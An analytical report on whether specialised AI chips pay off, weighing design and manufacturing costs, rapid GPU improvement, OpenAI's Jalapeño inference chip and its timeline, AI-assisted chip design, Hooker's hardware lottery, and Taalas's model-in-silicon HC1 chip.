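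| 22% (test scores after 2005) | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 48% (Thompson and Spanuth, 2000–2004) | 1.6 | 3.2 | 7.1 |
| 72% (Byrne and colleagues, 2009–2013) | 2.0 | 5.1 | 15 |

A team that finishes in 15 months loses at most half of its lead at any of these rates, but one that takes five years needs to know which rate is right to judge whether a specialised chip is justified.

### Design and manufacturing costs

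The figure of $30 million is far too low for a chip that has to compete with the latest GPUs. The consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS) estimates that developing a fairly large chip in the 2-nanometre manufacturing process costs $725 million. According to Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*, about $314 million of this pays for software and $154 million for verification, which means checking that the design works as intended. TrendForce's *TSMC’s 2nm Wafers Rumored to Soar to $30K Per Unit* (2025) repeats the same total from a Taiwanese newspaper, which attributed it to sources in the supply chain. Since the two totals are identical, they may well come from the same source.

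Estimates of this kind have tended to come down. Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost?* compares IBS's estimates from 2014 and 2018. IBS lowered its estimate for the 16- and 14-nanometre generation from about $310 million to $106 million, and for 28 nanometres from $85 million to $51 million. A similar reduction would bring its 2018 estimate for a 5-nanometre chip from $542 million to around $280 million.

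The first companies to use a new process pay to solve problems that later ones avoid. Designers also reuse large parts of earlier chips. Many AI chips are relatively simple too, because they repeat the same arithmetic unit thousands of times. The start-up Innovium built its first chip with $150 million of investors' money. Semiconductor Engineering still describes the headline numbers as being of the right order of magnitude for leading-edge designs.

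TechRadar's *Nvidia, look away! OpenAI is almost ready to deliver first prototype* relays a Reuters report that OpenAI's first chip could have cost more than $500 million to design. Capital Brief's *OpenAI finalising first custom chip design, says Reuters* adds that sending the finished design to the factory, called a tape-out, costs tens of millions of dollars and usually takes about six months. If the chip doesn't work, the company has to find the fault and pay for another tape-out.

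Manufacturing costs have risen even more than design costs. According to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*, the part of the GPU that does the calculating accounts for less than 15% of the cost. Fast memory costs $2,900 and the packaging that connects the parts costs $1,100. Thompson and Spanuth used a unit cost, κ, of $50, so the B200's is 128 times as large, while a design cost of $500 million is about 17 times their F. The number of chips needed depends on F divided by κ, which has fallen from 600,000 to about 78,000.

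Large buyers can therefore spread the design cost over many chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which has Google's TPUs manufactured, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. A design cost of $500 million would add $625 to each of those chips, about a tenth of what a B200 costs to make.

### When the rival is the next GPU

Thompson and Spanuth compared specialised chips with CPUs, but a company designing an AI chip today could buy GPUs instead, and GPUs are improving quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of the AI chips sold each quarter rose by 49% a year from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a likely range of 36% to 66%. It rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

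The estimate uses peak performance, which programs seldom reach, and it includes chips that Google and Amazon designed for themselves. But a comparison of two Nvidia GPUs gives a similar rate. The GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times the launch price of the P100 of 2016 and is roughly 200 times as powerful. It therefore offers 37 times as much performance per dollar, which over nine years is also a gain of about 49% a year. In an earlier study, Epoch AI found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.07 years for GPUs common in machine-learning research, or about 40% a year.

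AI chips face competition that improves about as fast as Thompson and Spanuth thought CPUs did from 2000 to 2004. A three-year delay reduces a new chip's advantage by a factor of 3.3. If a tape-out fails and takes six months to repeat, the advantage falls by a factor of 1.2, which may matter more than the tens of millions of dollars spent on the repeat.

OpenAI's inference chip, Jalapeño, shows the effect. OpenAI took nine months to get from the initial design to tape-out, which it believes is a record for an advanced chip of this kind. But Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, date the start of the project to mid-2024 and expect most of the production towards the end of 2027, more than three years later. In tests they watched in OpenAI's laboratory in 2026, Jalapeño did far more work per unit of power than Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. It produced almost the same number of tokens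 per dollar as Rubin, Nvidia's next generation.

Shan and colleagues consider Rubin the fairer comparison because it uses the same generation of memory and was already starting to reach customers. Jalapeño may still pull ahead, because Nvidia's results included speculative decoding and Jalapeño's did not. In this technique, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, which typically cuts the cost per token by a factor of three to five. But OpenAI supplied the numbers, and the tests used single requests, which are easier to handle than the long exchanges of AI agents. If GPUs keep improving by 49% a year, the best ones at the end of 2027 will also offer about 1.7 times as much performance per dollar as those of August 2026.

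Nvidia's profit margins are the main reason companies can design their own chips despite such fast competition. Thompson and Spanuth assumed equal profit margins on both kinds of chip, but Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB200 sells for $33,000 to $42,000 per GPU, several times what it costs to make. A company with its own design pays only the manufacturing cost and the margin of a partner such as Broadcom. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e costs Google about $4,100 and is slightly less powerful than Nvidia's H100, which sold for about $26,000 in 2025, so the TPU gives Google nearly six times as much performance per dollar. The break-even formula describes a different case, in which the specialised chip is faster and more expensive than its rival.

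A rough calculation shows how much the margin is worth. Suppose a company's own chip costs $6,400 to make and the partner keeps half of the selling price, so the company pays $12,800. If the chip matches the performance of a GPU that costs $37,000, the company saves $24,200 per chip. Even without a speed-up, it recovers a design cost of $500 million after about 21,000 chips.

Now suppose the chip only matches the GPU on sale three years earlier, when the design began. Newer GPUs do the same work for $37,000 / 3.3, or about $11,200, so the company loses money on every chip, however many it makes. At these prices, the saving on Nvidia's margin offsets about two years and eight months of GPU progress, and it would offset less if Nvidia cut its prices.

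A company that wants only 5,000 specialised chips needs a large speed-up to justify them, because the design adds $100,000 to the cost of each chip, bringing it to $112,800. The chip has to be three times as fast as the GPU on sale when it arrives. If it takes three years to arrive, it has to be ten times as fast as the GPU on sale when the project began. Few designs are likely to achieve this, since GPUs already contain circuits for the core arithmetic of neural networks.

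All these calculations leave out electricity, which can matter more than the price of the chip. Shan and colleagues write that OpenAI designed Jalapeño for work per watt because it is short of power for its data centres, not money or floor space. Jalapeño beat even Rubin on work per watt. In a building with a fixed power supply, a chip that does twice as much work per watt doubles the total output, so the owner may accept a higher price per chip.

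## How long a specialised chip takes to design, build and program

Moravec thought it took about five years to get a special-purpose machine's hardware and compilers working well enough for research. OpenAI reports nine months for its inference chip, Jalapeño, but that counts only the time to tape-out, when the company sent the finished design to the factory and no chip yet existed.

### The stages of development

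Companies rarely publish how long each stage takes, so most of the durations in this table are rules of thumb for a large chip.

| Stage | Work | Rough duration | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Engineers choose the calculating units, memory and connections, and simulate them | 3 to 12 months | Engineers and design tools |
| Circuit description | Engineers write code that states what each circuit does in every clock cycle | 12 to 24 months, including verification and layout | Engineers and design tools |
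| Verification | Engineers search that code for errors | Overlaps with circuit description | Engineers and design tools |
| Physical layout | Software places the circuits and wires, and engineers correct signals that arrive too late | Overlaps with verification | Engineers and design tools |
| Manufacture | After tape-out, factories make the first chips and mount them next to their memory | About 6 months | Factories |
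| Testing | Engineers run the samples and look for faults | 3 to 12 months, plus about 6 for each corrected version | Engineers, then factories |
| Software | Programmers write the compiler, drivers and low-level routines | Starts during the design and continues after launch | Programmers and their tools |
| Volume production | Factories make chips, memory and servers, and the owner installs them | A year or more | Factories and data-centre construction |

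The six-month figure for manufacturing comes from a Reuters report that TechCentral carried in February 2025. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* says only that the whole process normally takes several years for custom AI chips.

Better tools can shorten the work before tape-out and the writing of software, which are both expensive. Software and verification make up nearly two thirds of the estimated $725 million cost of a 2-nanometre chip. Tools can shorten manufacture much less, because a factory has to finish each layer of a chip before it starts the next. A customer can pay substantially more for faster manufacture, but this mainly reduces the time wafers spend waiting between machines.

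Companies also save time by overlapping the stages. According to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report from a chip designers' conference, OpenAI started designing its chip before the specification was complete. Its engineers repeatedly measured the design on simulated language-model work and revised it, and they were still making major changes on the day they froze the circuit description. OpenAI also has a simulator that predicts the chip's measured speed to within 5%, so programmers can estimate a routine's speed before running it on real hardware.

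### When Jalapeño's clock starts and stops

OpenAI (2026) announced the nine-month figure in June. At the conference in August, its engineers specified that the nine months run from the first circuit description to tape-out. They dated the architectural concept earlier, to late 2024.

Shan and colleagues, who write for the research firm SemiAnalysis, count about 16 months from mid-2024, when OpenAI began hiring the team, to tape-out in November 2025. The work may have started even earlier. When OpenAI and Broadcom announced their partnership in October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the two companies had already worked together for 18 months (Fortune, 2025), which goes back to April 2024.

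In February 2025, nine months before tape-out, TechCentral reported that OpenAI would finalise the design within the next few months. Sources already knew that the chip would have a grid of arithmetic units like the one in Google's TPU and fast stacked memory, and that it would be made with a 3-nanometre process. OpenAI had therefore made many of the main decisions before its nine months began.

The choice of end point makes a larger difference. According to Shan and colleagues, OpenAI had spent only three months testing real chips by late August 2026, so the first samples probably arrived in May, six months after tape-out. According to ServeTheHome's summary of the timeline, OpenAI's Codex model was running on the chip somewhat earlier, in "early 2026". OpenAI plans to begin using the chip by the end of 2026, but Axios reported that the company expected only a limited number of systems by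 then. Shan and colleagues' schedule puts most of the chips at the end of 2027.

Each period in the table starts in July 2024 unless another start is given. The last column shows how much GPU performance per dollar would grow over that period at 49% a year, Epoch AI's estimate for recent AI chips.

| Start | End | Months | GPU improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First circuit description, February 2025 | Tape-out, November 2025 | 9 | 1.3 times |
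| First hiring | Tape-out | 16 | 1.7 times |
| First hiring | Samples in the laboratory, about May 2026 | 22 | 2.1 times |
| First hiring | Planned first use, December 2026 | 29 | 2.6 times |
| First hiring | Most of the production, December 2027 | 41 | 3.9 times |

The fairest figure to compare with Moravec's five years is 29 months, because he also counted until a machine did useful work. If OpenAI meets its plan, it will have taken about half as long. The 41-month figure is more relevant to the effect on the supply of computing power. A chip meant to match the GPUs of late 2027 had to be about four times as good as the GPUs on sale when OpenAI started hiring.

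More than half of the 41 months came after tape-out. If AI tools had halved the nine months of detailed design, the total would have been only 11% shorter.

### What happens after tape-out

The first version of a chip rarely goes into mass production. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Builds Its Own AI Chip in Latest Challenge to Nvidia* (2026), even experienced chipmakers often need a few revisions before a design meets its specification. OpenAI had a second version of Jalapeño in the factory by August 2026, which Shan and colleagues expect to do about 25% more work per watt than the first. OpenAI was also collecting reliability data with data-centre operators and planned to continue until January.

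Problems outside the chip can also cause delays. In September 2026 Broadcom, which turned OpenAI's design into a manufacturable chip, said that it had started shipping Jalapeño. Its chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts that memory shortages and late data-centre buildings could still hold up customers, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026). He expected OpenAI to install 1.3 gigawatts of the chips in 2027. Shan and colleagues give the power of a 128-chip system as roughly 160 kilowatts, or about 1.25 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 1.3 gigawatts would be about a million chips.

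In early December OpenAI was still looking for places to put its Jalapeño chips. The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its 'Jalapeño' AI Chips in SB Energy* reported talks about installing some 300 megawatts of them, or around 240,000 chips by the same calculation, in a data centre it would lease from the developer SB Energy. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its Custom Jalapeno Chips*, adds that the site is near Austin, Texas, that SB Energy was still negotiating loans to build it, and that OpenAI was discussing other sites too. The report again gave late 2027 as the date for large quantities of the chips.

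Nvidia's Rubin GPU taped out in October 2025, a month before OpenAI's Jalapeño. By August 2026, complete Rubin systems were beginning to reach customers, while OpenAI had only engineering samples. Nvidia already had suppliers and buyers for a new generation, which may save it more time than a faster design would. But OpenAI was quicker with its tests, letting Shan and colleagues watch its benchmarks in August, whereas the only early results for Rubin came from samples at the cloud company CoreWeave.

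### How Jalapeño works

OpenAI designed Jalapeño only to run language models, which involves two kinds of work. When a model reads a prompt, it can process many tokens at once, so the speed of arithmetic sets the limit. When it writes an answer, it produces one token at a time and has to read its weights from memory for each one, so the speed of memory sets the limit. Some operators give the two jobs to separate groups of chips, but the mix of long prompts and long answers changes during the day, which leaves one group overloaded while the other is idle. OpenAI chose a single chip that does both jobs and turns off the parts it isn't using.

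Jalapeño has 216 gigabytes of memory, which it can read at up to 15.4 terabytes per second. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes how OpenAI divided the chip into 64 slices, each with its own share of the memory nearby. Software places the weights, and the data the model has stored about the conversation so far, in the slice that will use them. A dedicated network handles the exchanges between slices that language models need most often, and a slower, more flexible one handles the rest. This reduces the energy used to move data and the time arithmetic units spend waiting.

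It doesn't remove all the waiting. OpenAI calculated that the combined memory of 128 chips is fast enough for 1,000 to 2,000 tokens per second per user, but the measured maximum on Kimi K2.5, a model with a trillion weights, was 694.

Shan and colleagues call Jalapeño a general chip for inference and reject the common description of it as a chip for OpenAI's own models. They saw it run models from other companies. It also handles small and oddly shaped matrices better than the TPU, whose large grid is partly idle when a matrix does not fill it.

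### How Jalapeño compares with Nvidia's chips

OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) compares the chip with two versions of Nvidia's Blackwell generation on three models. The tests come from InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's public benchmark. Each request had about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, and neither side used speculative decoding. OpenAI divided tokens per second by each chip's rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. Multiplying the results by the same ratings gives the ratio per chip in the last column.

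| Model | Nvidia chip | Jalapeño, tokens per second per kilowatt | Nvidia, tokens per second per kilowatt | Ratio per watt | Ratio per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 85,448 | 44,960 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 19,641 | 11,781 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 18,195 | 11,862 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

On the two larger models, Jalapeño does less work per chip than the GB300 but uses half the power. The comparison therefore favours Jalapeño more for a buyer short of electricity, as OpenAI is, than for one short of chips. Rated power is an imperfect measure, because Jalapeño never used more than 550 watts for long in these tests and the ratings leave out the rest of the server. Shan and colleagues counted all the electricity a data centre draws and still found Jalapeño ahead of Blackwell in almost all cases.

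OpenAI also reports that Jalapeño answered between 1.7 and 3.6 times faster. Some of its other figures are much larger, such as 54 times the throughput on GPT-OSS, but they come from an extreme setting, the fastest speed at which a GB200 can serve a user. The GB200 reaches that speed only by serving one request at a time, which leaves most of its capacity idle, while Jalapeño can serve many users at that speed. The larger figure is useful to a company that sells very fast answers, but has little relevance to ordinary use.

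Nvidia's Rubin had succeeded Blackwell as Jalapeño's newest rival by the time OpenAI published the results. Tan told analysts that Jalapeño ran the most advanced models at half the cost of a GPU. He did not name the GPU, but he had just compared the chip with Blackwell. He called Jalapeño "comparable" to Rubin, and Shan and colleagues also found that the two chips produce almost the same number of tokens per dollar. If Tan's figure is right and refers to Blackwell, one new generation from Nvidia removed a twofold cost advantage before Jalapeño had served its first customer. Tan's company sells the chip, so his figure may overstate the original advantage.

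The comparison with Rubin is rough, since only the Nvidia results included speculative decoding. When OpenAI compared Jalapeño with a GB300 that used the technique on DeepSeek R1, Jalapeño's lead per watt fell from 1.7 to 1.5 times and its lead in response time from 3.6 to 2.2 times. The software for both Jalapeño and Rubin was also immature. In one case the OpenAI team more than doubled Jalapeño's throughput in under two weeks.

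Better software can therefore extend a chip's lead while newer rivals reduce it. Revising the hardware is slower. If GPUs' work per watt improves as quickly as their performance per dollar, it rises 25% in less than seven months. The second version of Jalapeño offers the same gain but takes about six months to manufacture, so the revision does little more than keep pace with GPUs.

### What AI contributed to Jalapeño

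OpenAI partly credits its own models for the nine-month record. AI tools proposed circuit variants, shortened the cycle of changing and testing the design, and improved the arithmetic units. OpenAI told Shan and colleagues that AI had made the matrix arithmetic units 10% smaller and the units that apply one instruction to many numbers 8% smaller.

A circuit that is 10% smaller leaves room for 11% more copies in the same space. GPUs improve by that much in about three months. The gain for the whole chip is below 11%, because the matrix units fill only part of it. The smaller circuits are useful, but they account for little of Jalapeño's lead over Blackwell. Jalapeño's arrangement of memory and its newer memory chips probably matter more.

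Nobody can tell how much time AI saved, since OpenAI did not design the same chip without it. The team was also experienced. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI reportedly builds custom AI chips as it embraces AMD* describes a team of about 20 engineers, led by people who had worked on Google's TPU. It had grown to 40 by February 2025. Broadcom contributed its own engineers and ready-made networking parts. Shan and colleagues accept that AI sped up the design, but they also credit a large budget and pragmatic decisions. Google took 15 months to get its first TPU into service without help from AI, although that chip was much simpler.

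AI made a clearer difference to the software. A language model runs on a chip through kernels, programs that each carry out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. Kernels must be written for the exact hardware, and some of Jalapeño's are about 3,000 lines long. OpenAI says its engineers used its coding tool, Codex, to get three models outside its original plans running at high speed within two months. When Shan and colleagues' benchmark required DeepSeek R1, OpenAI had no kernels for that model's unusual form of attention (the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones). Codex wrote them without help from the kernel engineers.

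AI-written kernels ran some parts of GPT-OSS 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as kernels written by human experts. OpenAI points out that this speedup applies only to those parts. If those parts took up half of the running time, the whole model would run 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast, by Amdahl's law.

OpenAI designed the Jalapeño chip with the expectation that AI would program it. On most AI chips, the programmer has to move data into fast local memory at the right moment. Jalapeño's cores have a cache, can run instructions out of order, and depend on fetching data before it is needed. Shan and colleagues think this design makes high speeds possible on small jobs, but it also makes the chip's behaviour harder to predict. Finding the best kernel by hand would take a lot of tedious trial and error, whereas Codex can try many versions and measure each one.

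A shortage of software held back both the CNAPS chip and Lisp machines. If AI can write good low-level software in weeks, a new chip needs far fewer programmers to become useful, which could weaken one of Moravec's main objections to special machines. OpenAI had an easier task than the makers of those machines, though, because it is its own customer and needs only a modest number of models to run well. A company that sells chips has to support whatever its buyers write.

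### AI agents that design whole processors

Several groups have let AI agents design complete processors. *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification* (December 2025) describes two simple processors designed this way, one of which ran on a reprogrammable chip. Engineers still guided the agents, especially in debugging. Each processor usually took around a million tokens of model input and output, which costs very little compared with an engineer's salary.

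Three months later, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026), in *Design Conductor*, reported an agent that worked alone. Within 12 hours of receiving a 219-word description, it produced several versions of a CPU that can run the Linux operating system. The agent wrote the circuit description and the tests, found its own errors, adjusted the design until the signals were fast enough for 1.48 billion cycles per second, and produced a layout ready for tape-out. Krishna and colleagues compare the CPU's speed with that of a 2011 Intel Celeron laptop chip. *CHIA* (2026), a framework for research on AI-driven chip design, also cites the second version of the team's agent, which built an inference accelerator in 80 hours.

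*ChipOmni* (November 2026) describes an agent that turned a plain-language specification into a finished layout for a small but complete computer on one chip, with no human intervention after the start. The chip combines a processor with memory, a timer and the circuits that connect it to other devices. It has 224,181 standard cells (ready-made groups of transistors) on 5.42 square millimetres. Standard checking programs found no violations of the manufacturing rules and no differences between the layout and the intended circuit.

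These designs are far smaller than an AI chip. The layout by Krishna and colleagues measures 70 by 70 micrometres, and Jalapeño's main piece of silicon, which is about as large as factories can print, would cover more than 100,000 times that area. The agents also used an existing, public instruction set and had many earlier processors of this type to learn from. An engineer planning a new AI chip must first decide what it should do well, which could not be settled in 219 words.

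Larger designs also take much longer to check. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025), a survey, explains that AI agents propose solutions, and conventional programs test them by calculating the circuit's timing and power use. An agent can therefore work no faster than those programs run. The survey also reports that training data is scarce because companies keep their industrial designs secret.

People still choose the direction in some of the newest work. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), a person set the goals, suggested major changes such as running several instructions at once, and decided when to stop. LLM agents did the detailed design and measured each version on a reprogrammable chip. This kind of testing is quick and reliable, but it only works for designs that fit on such a chip.

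An earlier dispute is a reason to be careful with claims about AI and chip layout. In 2021 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that a program trained by trial and error could arrange a chip's large memory blocks at least as well as human experts, in under six hours. Google used it for TPUs. In 2023 a group at the University of California, San Diego, led by Andrew Kahng, rebuilt the method and found that an older search technique and a commercial layout program generally did better. The Google team answered that the critics had not first trained the program on earlier chips and had given it much less computing power.

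Outsiders cannot settle the dispute by testing the method on Google's own chip designs, because Google has not published them. Both sides have a point, since pre-training was central to the original method, but results that only Google can properly test are weak evidence for everyone else. The possible effect on development time is also modest, because arranging memory blocks is one step of the physical layout. Even a perfect tool for it would save weeks out of a project that takes years.

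### Programmes that took longer or stalled

OpenAI's chip missed its first published schedule, even though its detailed design was possibly the fastest on record. TechCentral's sources expected OpenAI to test the chip in 2025 if all went well, and said the company was on track to meet an ambitious target of mass production in 2026. The samples arrived in 2026, and most of the production will come about a year after that target. eWeek reports that Tan did not expect full production until early 2028.

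Other large companies have had more trouble. The same report of February 2025 said that Microsoft and Meta had struggled for years to produce satisfactory chips. Meta dropped an early inference chip after a small trial and in 2022 ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs instead. In 2025 Microsoft's next AI chip, code-named Braga, slipped by at least six months, reportedly because of late design changes and high staff turnover. Shan and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that neither company's programme had succeeded, although both had worked on chips for much longer than OpenAI. They take this as a sign that avoiding Nvidia's profit margin is not enough to make a programme succeed.

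Both companies had money and access to the same factories, and they could hire the same kind of outside design firms. The Standard notes that Meta, Amazon and Google have all turned to firms such as Broadcom and Marvell for services that are hard to replicate in-house. The differences between the companies are harder to measure, and include the team's experience and how often its managers change the plan.

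A company estimating its own chances has little data to use, because the known schedules are skewed towards projects that went well. OpenAI announced its nine-month figure in a press release, while cancelled chips usually become known through leaks, often without a start date. Google's 15 months and OpenAI's planned 29 are therefore better read as what a strong team with a committed customer can achieve than as an average.

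## Whether AI methods stay the same long enough for fixed hardware

Chip designers have to guess which AI methods people will use years later. OpenAI chose the basic design of its inference chip, Jalapeño, in late 2024, and most of the chips will probably leave the factory at the end of 2027. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's AI chips typically last three to six years. If Jalapeño lasts as long, the design chosen in 2024 will have to suit the models of 2030 to 2033. If researchers switch to a very different method before then, OpenAI will have chips that are fast at calculations it no longer needs.

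### The hardware lottery

The choice of method also depends on the hardware. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker uses the title phrase for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are just as good. A researcher whose idea needs an unusual kind of calculation gets slow experiments and poor results, and may drop it even though it would have worked on another machine. Hooker argues that specialised chips make unusual ideas more expensive to try, because they speed up only the usual ones.

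Hooker's example is the capsule network, a type of image-recognition program. Convolutional networks recognise the parts of an object but represent their arrangement poorly, and they are bad at recognising rotated objects. Capsule networks are designed to correct these weaknesses with new kinds of calculation. Paul Barham and Michael Isard of Google reported in 2019 that these calculations ran reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs, which are built around matrix multiplication.

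GPUs put capsule networks at a disadvantage by speeding up competing methods, not by slowing capsule networks down. If a GPU runs a conventional network 35 times as fast as a CPU but a capsule network hardly any faster, a team working on conventional networks can try 35 versions in the time a capsule network team takes to try one. Hooker admits that nobody can say whether capsule networks would have succeeded on hardware that suited them.

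### Why neural networks had to wait

Most of Hooker's historical evidence comes from neural networks. Researchers published the main training method, backpropagation, in 1963 and later reinvented it twice. By 1989 they had used it to train convolutional networks, but the field as a whole accepted deep networks only after results such as AlexNet's in 2012. Hooker blames the delay largely on CPUs, which work through instructions one at a time and fetch all their data over a single channel to memory. Software was also an obstacle, because Lisp and Prolog, the usual AI languages until the mid-1990s, suited logical rules but were awkward for neural networks.

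Part of this account is doubtful, because circuits suited to neural networks existed twenty years before AlexNet. Hooker lists the Connection Machine among computers designed for logic programming and poorly suited to neural networks, but by Hammerstrom and Tahara's figures it trained a neural network much faster than a Cray 2 supercomputer did. Companies also sold chips made for neural networks, such as CNAPS, but found few buyers.

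However, they were far too small. A CNAPS chip had 256 kilobytes of memory, while AlexNet's 60 million weights would fill 60 megabytes even at one byte each. Researchers also lacked large sets of labelled pictures and techniques such as dropout. Neural networks needed a great deal of cheap computing power as well as the right kind of chip. The GPU supplied both because people who wanted better computer graphics had paid for its development.

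This history supports Hooker's warning about narrow designs. A company that built a chip around the leading AI methods of the 1980s would have built a Lisp machine. The GPU became useful for AI because programmers could use it in a way its designers had not planned.

The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, may be a more recent winner of the lottery. Before it appeared in 2017, programs for speech and translation mostly used long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which process their input one step at a time. Google's first TPU sped up LSTMs far less than convolutional networks. A transformer can process all the words of a training text at once, which suits parallel chips much better. Transformers also gave better results, so it's hard to say how much of their success they owe to the hardware.

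### Operations, network designs and models

How quickly a chip goes out of date depends on what its designers have fixed in the circuits.

| What the circuits fix | Example | How long it lasts | Chip that depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A basic operation | Matrix multiplication | More than 30 years so far | Google's TPU |
| A network design | The transformer | Since 2017, with many changes to its parts | Jalapeño, to some extent |
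| A single model | Llama 3.1 8B | Usually months until a better one appears | Taalas's HC1 |

Hooker calls matrix multiplication a "safe target" for chip designers because so many commercial products rely on it. Citing Jeff Dean of Google, Hooker writes that hardware is worth building only if its use lasts more than three years, and matrix multiplication easily meets that condition. The number of bits used to store each value changes faster. The first TPU multiplied 8-bit numbers, and many newer chips have circuits for 4-bit numbers.

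The first TPU also shows why designers avoid fixing more than the basic operation in hardware. In mid-2016 LSTMs made up 29% of its work, and a year later researchers published the transformer, which would largely replace them. If Google had wired its LSTMs into the silicon, much of the chip would soon have been obsolete. Because the TPU was programmable, Google could run other networks on it.

Individual models change fastest. PrismML's *Bonsai 27B gguf* describes a compressed version of Qwen3.6-27B, a freely available language model. By early November 2026, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) was already writing about Qwen 3.8 27B. OpenAI says it designed Jalapeño "with flexibility to work with all LLMs" (large language models). New weights can therefore replace the old ones in its memory.

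### Changes that existing chips could absorb

Qwen3.6-27B differs from earlier transformers in its attention. Standard attention compares each new token with all the previous ones, so the work per token and the amount of stored data grow with the length of the text. About three quarters of the attention in Qwen3.6-27B is linear attention, which instead keeps a running summary of fixed size.

PrismML also reduced the model's language weights to 1.125 bits each, so all 27 billion take up about 3.8 gigabytes, compared with 54 at 16 bits. No current GPU was designed for such a model, but PrismML wrote new kernels that run it on Nvidia and Apple chips. OpenAI similarly used Codex to write Jalapeño kernels for DeepSeek R1's unusual attention.

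Chip owners needed only new software to run these forms of attention because they still consist mostly of multiplying and adding large arrays of numbers. A chip with the usual attention fixed in its circuits could not have run most of the attention in Qwen3.6-27B. AI coding tools also weaken Hooker's argument somewhat, since they make it easier to adapt an unusual idea to an existing chip. But they can't help much with an idea like the capsule network if its calculations don't fit the chip's circuits.

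Hooker expected hardware to catch up with methods that had already proved useful, such as compression. This has since happened with standard 4-bit formats. Hooker was more doubtful that making networks ever larger would keep producing gains, and compared the effort to building a ladder to the moon. In the six years since, laboratories have trained far larger models, and these have kept improving. That has benefited anyone who committed to matrix multiplication, but we don't know what other methods might have achieved with the same investment.

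### How Taalas built a model into a chip

Taalas went to the opposite extreme from OpenAI with its HC1 chip, announced in February 2026. According to The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026), the chip stores the weights of Llama 3.1 8B in mask ROM, a read-only memory whose contents the factory sets when it prints the chip's wiring. Ljubisa Bajic, the chief executive, says a single transistor stores a four-bit weight and also does the multiplication, but he has not revealed how.

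This removes the main limit on how fast a language model can write, which is the need to read the weights from memory for every token. At four bits each, 8 billion weights fill 4 gigabytes, so 17,000 tokens per second for one user would require

4 gigabytes × 17,000 per second = 68 terabytes per second

or more than four times what Jalapeño's memory can deliver. In the HC1 the weights never move.

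heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* measured almost 16,000 tokens per second on the public demonstration, so the speed is real. It lists about 230 tokens per second for Nvidia's H200 GPU and 1,936 for Cerebras, which makes very large AI chips. These are speeds for a single user, though. A GPU can use each reading of the weights for many users at once, so its total output is much higher than 230 tokens per second, and the HC1's advantage in total output is smaller than the comparison suggests.

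Part of the HC1 remains changeable. A block of ordinary on-chip memory (SRAM) holds the data for the current conversation and any low-rank adapters, which are small corrections to the fixed weights. If W is a fixed matrix of weights and x is its input, the chip calculates

y = Wx + B(Ax)

where A and B are two narrow matrices that the customer can train. For a W of 4,096 by 4,096, a typical size in this model, A and B of width 16 hold 131,000 numbers, under 1% of W's 16.8 million. Adapters of this size can teach a model a style or a narrow task, but are a poor way to give it large amounts of new knowledge.

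The conversation memory is probably a tighter limit. Llama 3.1 8B stores 65,536 numbers for every token of the conversation. The HC1 has 53 billion transistors, and the weights need at least 8 billion of them. SRAM normally takes six transistors per bit. Even if the other 45 billion were all SRAM, they would hold only about 14,000 tokens at 8 bits per number, while the model can handle 128,000. Linear attention would reduce the memory needed, but Taalas cannot add it to a finished chip.

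### The cost of using few bits

Bajic says Taalas invented its own three- and six-bit formats for the HC1's weights because nobody had standardised low-precision formats when the design began. The industry then settled on 4-bit formats, which Taalas plans to use in its second generation, HC2. The HC1's formats were therefore out of date by the time the chip appeared.

The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, written by a contractor who worked on the chip's compression, says that the compression "clearly impacts model quality" but that improving it is the easy part. PrismML's results suggest that this may be right. Its *Bonsai 8B gguf* reports an average score of 70.5 on six kinds of test for a one-bit model with 8 billion weights, which the company says matches uncompressed models of that size. But the owner of an HC1 has to buy a new chip to benefit from better compression, whereas a GPU owner can download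 the improved weights the same day.

The HC1's speed can make up for some of its model's weakness. The Kaitchup notes that a fast model can write several answers and keep the best, or reason at greater length before answering. At 17,000 tokens per second, the HC1 could make about 24 attempts in the time Jalapeño takes to make one with Kimi K2.5 at the fastest speed measured. Making many attempts works well when a program can check the answers, as with much computer code, but if the model lacks the necessary knowledge, all 24 may be wrong.

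### Two months from model to card

Taalas says it can turn a model it has never seen into working cards in two months. Only two layers of metal differ from one model's chip to the next, so the factory could presumably make most of each chip in advance and add those layers when the weights arrive. The HC1 also doesn't need the stacked memory and complex packaging that make other AI chips slower to manufacture.

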